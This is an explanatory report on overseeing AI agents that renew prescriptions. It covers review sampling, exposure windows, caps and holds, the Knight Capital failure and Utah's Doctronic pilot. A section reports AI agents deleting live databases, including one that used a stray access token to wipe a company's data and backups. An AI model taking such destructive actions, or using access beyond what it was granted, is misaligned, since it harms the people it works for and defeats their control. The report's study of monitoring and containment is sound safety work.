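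Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure whether approval works. There is less reason to think it makes reviewers more alert, an effect Evans and colleagues did not test. Clinicians may also resent it, so the clinic should tell them that it seeds errors, but not when, and should use the results to change workloads and screens before judging anyone's performance.

In sampled second review, another clinician rechecks some of the approved cases, which catches few errors directly. If 14 errors have passed among 994 approved renewals, a random sample of 50 has only an even chance of including any of them. But over ten such batches, the samples would include about seven errors, enough to reveal a pattern such as a repeated failure to notice old blood tests. The second clinician should not see the first one's decision, and she too will be looking for something rare. A clinic could start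 by reviewing every approved case a second time and review fewer as evidence accumulates, much as Utah's renewal trial does with its physician checks. None of the trials described here measured how many errors second review of an agent's actions would prevent.

The evidence for workload limits is indirect but fairly strong. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the likelihood of primary care clinicians accepting a reminder from their record system fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit. The study was observational, so visits with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Nobody has established how many renewals a clinician can properly approve in an hour.

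A clinic can still find a sensible limit from its own data by comparing the share of seeded errors caught early in a session with the share caught after the hundredth case. If the remaining renewals wait once a clinician reaches the limit, some patients will run out of tablets, so the clinic needs a second clinician or a queue that puts patients with the fewest tablets left first.

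## Limiting irreversible harm

Some wrong renewals will get past both the pre-action check and the clinician. The harm then depends on how many go out before someone notices and whether the clinic can still cancel them.

### What the clinic can still undo

Designers often label an agent's actions as reversible or irreversible, as Fatouros and colleagues do in their approval tiers. Two labels are too few for medicine, where many actions fall in between. A clinic can't undo these actions, but it can offset some of their effect with a later one, called a compensating action.

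The right label also changes over time. Until the pharmacy dispenses the lisinopril, the clinic can cancel the order with almost no consequences. Once the patient has the tablets at home, someone has to reach her and ask her not to take them. After she has taken them, a doctor can treat the raised potassium but can't undo the dose.

| Action | When someone can undo it | When someone can only compensate | When it is final |
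|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Until the pharmacy dispenses it | While the patient has unused tablets | Once she has taken them |
| Sending a chart to the wrong office | Until the message leaves | While the recipient can delete it unread | Once somebody has read it |
| Deleting a database | While a complete copy survives | While staff can re-enter data from other records | Once no source remains |
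| Refusing to pay for a treatment | Until the patient acts on the refusal | While late payment still helps | Once her condition has worsened |

A mistaken prescription renewal may remain correctable for days, because many patients request renewals before they run out of tablets. A chart sent to the wrong person can cause an irreversible loss of privacy within a minute. A clinic that ranks actions only by the severity of possible harm will overlook this difference in timing. Actions that quickly become irreversible need controls beforehand, even if the harm is moderate.

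### How long a fault runs

The number of harmful actions depends on speed, the share of actions that are harmful, and the exposure window, which is the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone stops its effects:

harmful actions = actions per hour × harmful share × exposure window

Suppose a large health system's agent renews 600 prescriptions an hour, and a faulty update makes 1% of the renewals harmful. Over four hours, the agent would make 600 × 0.01 × 4 = 24 harmful renewals. If someone stopped it after 30 minutes, it would make 3. If the software made it wait for a check after every 200 renewals, it would make about 2 before the first check, regardless of its speed. An agent ten times as fast would reach that check in two minutes instead of 20.

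A check limits harm only if it finds the fault. If 2 of the 200 renewals in a batch are harmful and a reviewer opens 20 at random, she has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. If she lets the agent continue each time she finds nothing, the fault will run for about five batches on average before she finds it, and produce about ten harmful renewals. She would do better to look first at the patients with the highest or oldest potassium results.

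The window includes the time it takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. A stop button shortens only the last step, and in a four-hour window, three and a half hours may pass before anyone suspects a problem. Khan and colleagues propose testing an agent in staged scenarios before launch and recording how long detection takes, whether containment works and how severe the remaining harm is. The clinic could plant a fault in a rehearsal and time how long its staff take to respond.

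### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In finance, a brief fault has been enough to ruin a firm. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a fault at Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, that ran for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and cost it more than $460 million. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterward. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders arrived with the flag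 set, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but no software enforced it. At the positions' average growth rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

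Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's attempt at repair made things worse. While SMARS was still trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so further orders triggered it there too. Rolling back to an earlier version, a common remedy for a bad update, helps only if that version is safe under present conditions. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the damage whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure specifying when its engineers should do so.

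None of this involved AI, and a renewal agent is far slower than a trading system, but the clinic whose agent renewed 300 prescriptions over a weekend had the same weakness. It could have counted the orders exactly afterwards, but nothing would have stopped the agent from renewing more.

### Limits that work before the order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to broker-dealers with access to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to do the following:

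- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders of abnormal price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and apparent duplicates
- send reports of completed trades immediately to the staff who monitor them.

The firm must have direct and exclusive control over these limits, with narrow exceptions. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The certificate gives the SEC a named person to question, which it would not have if the limits existed only in a supplier's settings.

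The rule lets each firm set the size of its limits. SEC staff say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a firm should be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure. They also say that pre-trade checks must be automated if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, so having a person watch a screen is not enough.

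Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. It listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders too. The firm paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

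Firms still get these limits wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspections by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, have no procedure for reversing temporary increases, or rely on vendors' controls without understanding them. All of these mistakes could easily happen in a clinic. After a holiday, for example, a manager might raise the agent's hourly cap to clear the backlog and forget to lower it, so the software should make every increase expire automatically.

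The clinic needs caps on volume and dose. If its weekend agent had been allowed only 50 renewals before a person reviewed them, 50 patients would have been exposed instead of 300. A dose cap of 40 mg would stop an order for 200 mg caused by an extra zero.

A dose cap doesn't catch errors below the limit, such as an order of 40 mg for a patient who should take 20 mg. An agent can also send the same patient two orders that are each under the cap but together exceed it, so the software has to add up everything the patient receives. Some patients need doses above the cap, so clinicians need a quick way to order those doses themselves.

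### Holding an action back

With draft and commit, the agent prepares an order that changes nothing outside the clinic, and a separate step sends it. This keeps the action reversible while someone checks it. The method fails if the draft has effects of its own. The clinic's website might show the patient a message that her renewal is ready, or another doctor might see the draft in the chart and assume she is taking the drug. It also fails if staff can commit drafts in bulk, because a "send all" button lets them send 200 orders without deciding on each one.

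With a timed hold, the order leaves after a set delay unless someone cancels it. If the clinic can cancel everything still waiting when it discovers a fault, the formula becomes:

harmful orders sent = actions per hour × harmful share × (exposure window − hold)

The result is zero if the hold is longer than the window. In the example, a one-hour hold reduces 24 harmful renewals to 18 if the fault runs for four hours. If the clinic notices the fault within 30 minutes, no harmful renewal is released. A hold is therefore much more useful to a clinic that detects faults quickly. If nobody looks for faults during the hold, it only delays the harmful renewals.

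Timed holds can also fail when the clinic stops the agent but not the queue, because the queue will keep sending the agent's prepared orders for another hour. The stop has to halt both the agent and the queue.

Two-person release requires two people to approve an action before it takes effect. It is useless if the second person approves because the first one did, so each should see the evidence and decide separately. It would cost far too much for 600 renewals an hour, but it suits rare actions with wide effects, such as installing an update, raising a cap or deleting a set of records. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode.

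### When agents delete live data

In 2026 AI agents deleted several live databases, and whether the data could be recovered often depended on a detail the owner hadn't known about. The best documented case is PocketOS, a small company whose software manages reservations and customer records for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the name lifeof_jer. He says the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

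Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the provider, Railway, reports that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an older interface. This interface deleted data immediately, while customers who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that another customer had lost data through the same command eleven days earlier, though it is unclear whether an AI agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the interface, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

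Crane and Railway each had reason to blame the other, but their accounts agree on how the deletion happened. The agent's "confession" adds little to those accounts, because a model generates an explanation of its own action the same way it generates any other output.

Railway later recovered all the data, so the provider, at least, could reverse a deletion that its own employee had described as permanent. The recovery didn't undo the disruption to rental firms, which, according to Crane, lost reservations and in some cases could not find the records of customers who had come to collect a car. A hospital in the same position would be treating patients without their medicine lists.

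Other accounts are less well documented. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published in the Russian trade press in July, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one and that backups restored only part of the lost data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim that an agent deleted a finished season of a TV show. These stories show what can go wrong, but because such stories attract attention, they don't show how often it happens.

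PocketOS had backups but lost them in the same request, so the clinic should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach. It should also practise restoring them, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

Restoring a good backup still loses everything entered after the backup was made. Suppose a clinic copies its records at midnight and an AI agent deletes them at 3 p.m. The restored records will lack fifteen hours of entries. The pharmacy will still have that morning's orders, but the clinic will have no record of sending them, so a doctor may prescribe the same drug again. An allergy that a nurse entered at noon will be missing. Staff have to check the restored records against those of the pharmacy and laboratory before relying on them.

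### Offsetting what has already happened

When an action spans several organisations, nobody can reverse all of it at once. To raise a patient's dose, for example, the clinic's software has to cancel the old prescription, send a new one and update her medicine list. If the new order fails after the cancellation, she has no prescription. Database engineers handle such sequences by defining a compensating action for each step in advance. Here, the software would reissue the old prescription.

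An action meant to undo a mistake may come too late. Suppose the clinic cancels a dangerous prescription renewal at 10:20, but the pharmacy dispensed the tablets at 10:05. If the clinic's software marks the order as cancelled as soon as it sends the message, the chart will show that the patient isn't taking a drug she has just been given. Until the pharmacy confirms the cancellation, the software should show only that the clinic has requested it. If the pharmacy replies that it has already dispensed the tablets, or doesn't reply, someone has to phone the patient.

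Compensating too broadly can also hurt people. After the weekend with 300 renewals, the clinic could message every patient to stop taking lisinopril. That would protect the few whose potassium was high, but the others' blood pressure might rise. With the log, staff can instead look up each patient's latest potassium result, phone those with the highest values first and arrange blood tests for those with no recent result. The agent that caused the problem should not be involved, since it may misread the same results again.

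### Stopping an insulin pump

Medicine already uses automated systems that would be dangerous to switch off abruptly. An automated insulin dosing system reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and directs a pump to deliver it, without anyone approving each dose. MobiHealthNews quotes the FDA as warning that wrong or delayed insulin from the first controller of this kind could make a patient's blood glucose dangerously low or high. High glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. So neither giving insulin nor withholding it is a safe default.

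The FDA regulates the two halves separately, in its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) for the software and its *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) for the pump. The main requirements on containment and records are these:

| Subject | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Controls for identified hazards, shown to work in the final design | The same; labelling must also state the minimum and maximum rates and doses |
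| Bad data | Must keep operating safely when data falls outside the specified bounds | The same |
| Lost connection | Must maintain safe therapy during and after the interruption | The same, for example by returning to a safe rate programmed in advance |
| Event log | Commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and responses to them, lost and restored connections | The same, plus all drug delivery |

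Neither regulation sets a maximum dose. As with the SEC's rule for brokers, the manufacturer chooses the limits and has to show that they control the risk. The logs are more specific than those the AI Act requires of most high-risk systems. The controller has to store the pump's confirmations as well as its own commands, so an investigator can tell which doses the controller ordered and which the pump accepted.

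Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents, describes how the Omnipod 5 meets the requirement for a safe fallback. If the controller receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, the patient gets at most a preprogrammed background rate of insulin. Normal automatic dosing resumes when a valid reading arrives.

The Omnipod's fallback works when the sensor fails because the background rate requires no sensor reading. A clinic can design a fallback for its renewal agent in the same way. If the agent malfunctions, a fixed rule could read the potassium result directly from the laboratory record and renew prescriptions at the existing dose for seven days instead of 90. That would cover most patients over the weekend. But if the laboratory's data were wrong, the rule would repeat the error, so people would have to handle the renewals.

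### What a stop costs

Returning to manual work is difficult. At two minutes per renewal, one clinician can handle 30 an hour, so the health system in the earlier example would need 20 clinicians to keep pace with its agent, and it won't have that many to spare. If it stops the agent for four hours and has no fallback, 2,400 requests will be delayed. If one in a hundred of those patients has no tablets left, 24 people will go without medication, the same number who would have received a harmful renewal if the faulty agent had kept running for those four hours.

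For most people, missing a dose or two of lisinopril is much less harmful than taking it with a dangerously high potassium level. Suppose a harmful renewal is, on average, 20 times as bad as a short delay for someone who has run out. Each hour, stopping leaves 6 people without tablets, while continuing causes 6 harmful renewals if the fault is real. Stopping is then better if the chance of a real fault exceeds one in 20.

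That threshold would be very different for a drug that patients can't safely miss, such as insulin or some epilepsy medicines. The clinic should therefore be able to stop the agent for one drug or one type of action and leave the rest running. It should set these thresholds in advance with its clinicians and pharmacists, because they are hard to set well during an incident.

Holds can cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. An hour's delay does no harm to a patient who has a week of tablets left, but it could be fatal for someone who needs an antibiotic for sepsis. The length of a hold should depend on how soon the patient needs the drug as well as on how dangerous a mistake would be. For urgent treatment, it may be safest to have a clinician place the order without a hold.

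Manual work also gets harder the longer the clinic goes without it. After a year with the agent, new staff may never have processed a renewal themselves, and the clinic may have moved experienced staff to other work. Rehearsing manual renewals on a quiet afternoon would show how many requests staff can handle in an hour. The clinic also needs to be able to list, without the agent, the patients with the fewest tablets left.

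Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent without first asking the supplier or a manager. Restarting it should require a second person and an explanation of what went wrong, because the exposure window reopens if the fault is still there.

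## Letting an AI system act without review of each case

When a clinician must approve every prescription renewal, an AI agent saves her little time and some errors still get through. Many clinics will therefore want the agent to send routine orders by itself. A cautious way to do this is staged release, in which people review every case at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions.

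### What Utah agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company while it tests a product. The office and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division would take no action for 12 months against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals. Federal law still applies, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

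The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it and it is on a list of 192 drugs. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs. The list includes lisinopril and blood thinners such as apixaban. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state has since removed one or two drugs from the list (accounts differ on the number).

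A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a network for prescription data, in case a doctor has changed the dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether she has had the laboratory tests she needs. If guidelines support renewal, the order goes to her pharmacy labelled as AI-generated. The system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician. But if the system can't match the patient to the bottle, the agreement provides only for a polite refusal and a technical support address, even if she has run out of tablets.

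For lisinopril, the laboratory question is a weak point. The agreement doesn't require the system to have access to the result, and a patient can truthfully say she had her blood test without knowing that her potassium was 5.9. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to patients' health records in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, later listed improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

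Under the agreement, the licensing division will also not enforce its conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Once physicians stop reviewing every case, a renewal could carry the name of a doctor who never saw it and would not be disciplined by the division for it. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, whose malpractice insurance reportedly holds the system to the same standard as a physician. The insurance can compensate patients, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the decision to them.

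### Which phase applies

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some press reports described the last phase as if it had already begun. In January, Becker's Hospital Review wrote that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article said doctors were checking the early ones. In April, state officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician reviewed and approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical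 board*, still described renewals without a doctor.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced phase two since. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) describes the pilot as still running.

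Becker's Hospital Review and the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so that would require 2,250 reviews. But the agreement sets the total at 250 patients across all 192 drugs. Five of these are blood thinners or similar drugs. If requests were spread evenly across the drugs, physicians would see only six or seven requests for those five before phase two began.

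It is also unclear what Doctronic has to achieve to move on. The state's April letter says the company must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare summarise. Out of every 100 requests:

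- The AI recommended 72 for renewal. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information for about 6.
- The AI escalated the other 28 to a physician. Reviewers thought about 19 of these escalations were appropriate and about 9 were overcautious.

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. The state also reports that at least one of two physicians supported the AI in 97% of its recommendations. The economics blog post *Doc in a Box* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) calls the results very reasonable.

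The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because adding a second physician's opinion could only raise it. If two physicians each objected to 9% of the recommendations at random, about 99% would still have at least one approval. An investigator should start with the remaining 3%, about 2 in every 100 requests, because the cases where both physicians wanted more information are the most useful.

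The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to its slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which suggests that many of the disagreements are matters of judgement.

### Why agreement is not an outcome

Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a salt substitute, the physician wouldn't know the patient used one, and both could approve a dangerous renewal. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion could also agree with it more often because of automation bias. Disagreement doesn't prove that a renewal would have caused harm, since a cautious doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out normal.

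To measure outcomes for lisinopril, someone has to check the patients' potassium and blood pressure some weeks later and find out whether they went to hospital. They also have to compare these patients with similar ones who renewed their prescriptions in the ordinary way, some of whom will have run out of tablets while they waited.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who collapses three weeks later may never tell the company. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the reported disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had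 scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

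The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Reviews with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (the size of Doctronic's phase one) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but 250 clean reviews aren't enough to distinguish a very safe system from one that makes one serious error per hundred renewals. If the reviews find a single serious error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of reviews, so the clinic would need about 4,700 reviews to support a limit of 0.1%.

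The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean reviews support a limit of 2.4% instead of 1.2%. If the chart or the patient's answers omit the crucial fact, more reviews of the same information won't help.

A limit of 0.1% may be stricter than ordinary care. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and nobody in the pilot has measured how often those renewals are wrong. If physicians make serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, an AI system that makes them in 0.2% could prevent harm, and the clinic would be wrong to reject it for exceeding the 0.1% limit. Comparing the two rates requires checking outcomes in the same way for physicians and the AI system.

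### When the model or the patients change

When an AI system is updated, the clean record of the earlier version does not carry over to the new one. Regular updates are expected under Doctronic's agreement, including training the AI on feedback from clinical outcomes, but no clause requires fresh approval when the model changes. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases, given how often physicians found it overcautious.

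That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But if the tuned system renews all 9 requests in every 100 that it used to escalate unnecessarily, it will be approving cases of a kind it has no record of approving. It may also start approving some of the 19 that it was right to escalate, and the existing reviews of easier renewals can't show whether it does.

The error rate can also change when the mix of patients changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the system makes serious errors in 2% of renewals for patients with kidney disease and 0.05% of other renewals. If 2% of its patients have kidney disease, the overall rate is about 0.09%. If the clinic then opens the service to a kidney unit and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.44%, almost five times as high. Only about five of the first 250 patients would have had kidney disease, so a clean record for those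 250 would have been almost no evidence of how safe the system was for kidney patients.

Restarting the count after every change would be safest, but it would discourage Doctronic from fixing faults. A regulator could let the company make a change immediately if the change only adds reasons to escalate, provided the company reports it and has enough physicians for the extra cases. Any change that lets the AI approve more, such as a new drug or a looser threshold, would need the regulator's approval first. So would a new underlying model, because its effects are hard to predict.

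The company could begin by running the new version on stored cases and having physicians examine every case where its decision differs from the old version's. But Doctronic's system also interviews patients, and a stored conversation can't show whether the new version would have asked about the salt substitute. Physicians would therefore still need to review some live cases before the renewals go out.

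### The dispute over the pilot

The state mainly argues that the programme would improve access to care. Officials told Fortune (2026) that it could cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve doctors, especially in rural areas. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

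The shortage is a good reason to run a trial, but phase one can't relieve it much because a physician still reviews every renewal. Most of the benefit would come in the later phases, when physician review would also protect patients less.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

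The state refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had vetted the system before launch, a physician approved every renewal, and officials could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. This was a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't settle whether phases two and three would be safe or justify launching without consulting the board. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews in a newer pilot.

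Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, take a position between the two. They oppose moving to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that such renewals are safe and effective. Phase one could continue under that condition, and the state's independent evaluation could supply some of the evidence.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who is on Utah's advisory group, considers most of the drugs low-risk but says that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because the question has not been brought to them. She also warns of scope creep in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, meaning that approval of one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

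Her second warning already has some support. Utah has approved Legion Health's system to renew some psychiatric drugs and Nolla Health's to write first prescriptions for acne. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. But some newer agreements are stricter. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI, another renewal service, will start with lower-risk drugs and have clearer liability terms, better access to health records and outside evaluation.

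### Should states license clinical AI?

Physician Eric Bressman and his colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. One of the models on Utah's slides takes this approach. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards for as long as the system was in use.

Licensing suits a system that does many clinical tasks, because no single test covers them all. It would also create a standing authority that could restrict or suspend the system. But we license doctors on the assumption that they will change little from month to month, whereas a company can quickly replace its model. A fault in a licensed model also affects more people than one doctor's bad habit, because it affects everyone who uses the model. A licence for AI would have to cover a particular version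 and limit how many patients it could treat before the next check.

Some proposals would make it hard to take authority back from an AI system. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, compares clinical AI to nurse practitioners, who also gained authority through supervised practice. It would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, to stop doctors from using such rules to protect their own business. That concern is reasonable, but the requirement would also slow a restriction prompted by real injuries.

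Utah is considering a stricter approach. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft state law published on 24 November 2026 would let systems that act without meaningful review operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third phases would both lack meaningful review under that definition.

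### What a release rule needs

A release rule states in advance what an AI system must achieve before people review less of its work. Utah's newer pilots, Legion and Nolla, come closer to having one than the Doctronic pilot does. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's limits. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe Nolla's.

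| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later checks | Required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No stated pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | Agreement of at least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

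Agreement above 98% allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests, and the rule as described doesn't distinguish trivial disagreements from dangerous ones. Nolla's second condition is better because it concerns a specific dangerous error, failing to stop when a patient should not have the drug. But Nolla can test it only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If the first 100 include ten such patients and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could test this more thoroughly with invented patients.

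A better rule would start with an error limit. The clinic might define a serious error as a renewal that an independent panel thinks could put the patient in hospital, and accept no more than one in 1,000. It would then need about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors before letting the agent act without review. It should count high-risk groups separately. If it sees too few patients with kidney disease to tell whether the agent meets the limit for them, a clinician should keep approving their renewals.

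Reviewers have to keep sampling cases after release, and the sample has to be large enough to find a problem. If the agent sends 2,000 renewals a month and 1% of them (20) contain serious errors, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of those 20, and a 10% sample has an 88% chance. For some of the sampled cases, the reviewer should phone the patient and look up new laboratory results, because a reviewer who only rereads the agent's notes would miss what the agent missed.

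The rule should also include a trigger for returning to full review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't specify when the state should do so. The clinic could automatically require approval of every case again if reviewers find two or more serious errors in a batch of 500 renewals. If the true error rate had risen to 1%, a batch would set off this trigger about 96% of the time. At the acceptable rate of 0.1%, it would do so about 9% of the time, so the clinic would occasionally return to full review unnecessarily. A single confirmed serious injury should also trigger full review.

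The rule should also list the changes that require re-approval and name the person who decides. That person should not work for the supplier, which earns more when the AI handles more cases. The clinic must also keep enough clinicians available to resume full review, or a manager may hesitate to restrict the AI when the trigger is met.

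## Reconstructing an incident

Returning to full review protects future patients, but it doesn't explain how an earlier patient was hurt. Suppose a woman collapses nine days after the clinic renewed her lisinopril, and the hospital finds that her potassium is dangerously high, at 6.8 mmol/L. Her chart lists a result of 5.9 from the Friday before the renewal. The clinic's protocol doesn't allow renewal above 5.0, so it looks as if the agent, the check and the clinician all ignored the result.

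### The first hours

The clinic starts with the patients. It tells the hospital what the woman was taking and asks her family to set aside and keep the tablets. Since nobody knows the cause yet, staff also look for other patients at risk, starting with the highest potassium results among those whose lisinopril the clinic renewed in the past two weeks.

The clinic then restricts the agent by blocking its orders at the gateway. This stops further harm and leaves everything behind the gateway unchanged, whereas restarting the agent or installing a fix can destroy evidence.

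Next, staff turn off automatic deletion and updates, and copy the following:

- the logs of the agent and the pre-action check, with their latest hash codes
- the model version, prompt, settings and rules in use on the day of the renewal
- the stored approval screen.

They note who made each copy and when, and work only on the copies. On the same day, they ask the supplier, the laboratory and the pharmacy in writing to preserve their records, because any of them might otherwise delete relevant records on schedule.

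### The timeline

The investigator puts the events in order using the records of every organisation involved. In this case the result might look like this:

| Time | Event | Whose record |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:10 | A nurse takes a blood sample | Clinic |
| Friday 22:00 | The connection that delivers laboratory results stops working | Clinic's network log |
| Saturday 11:20 | The laboratory releases the result, 5.9 | Laboratory |
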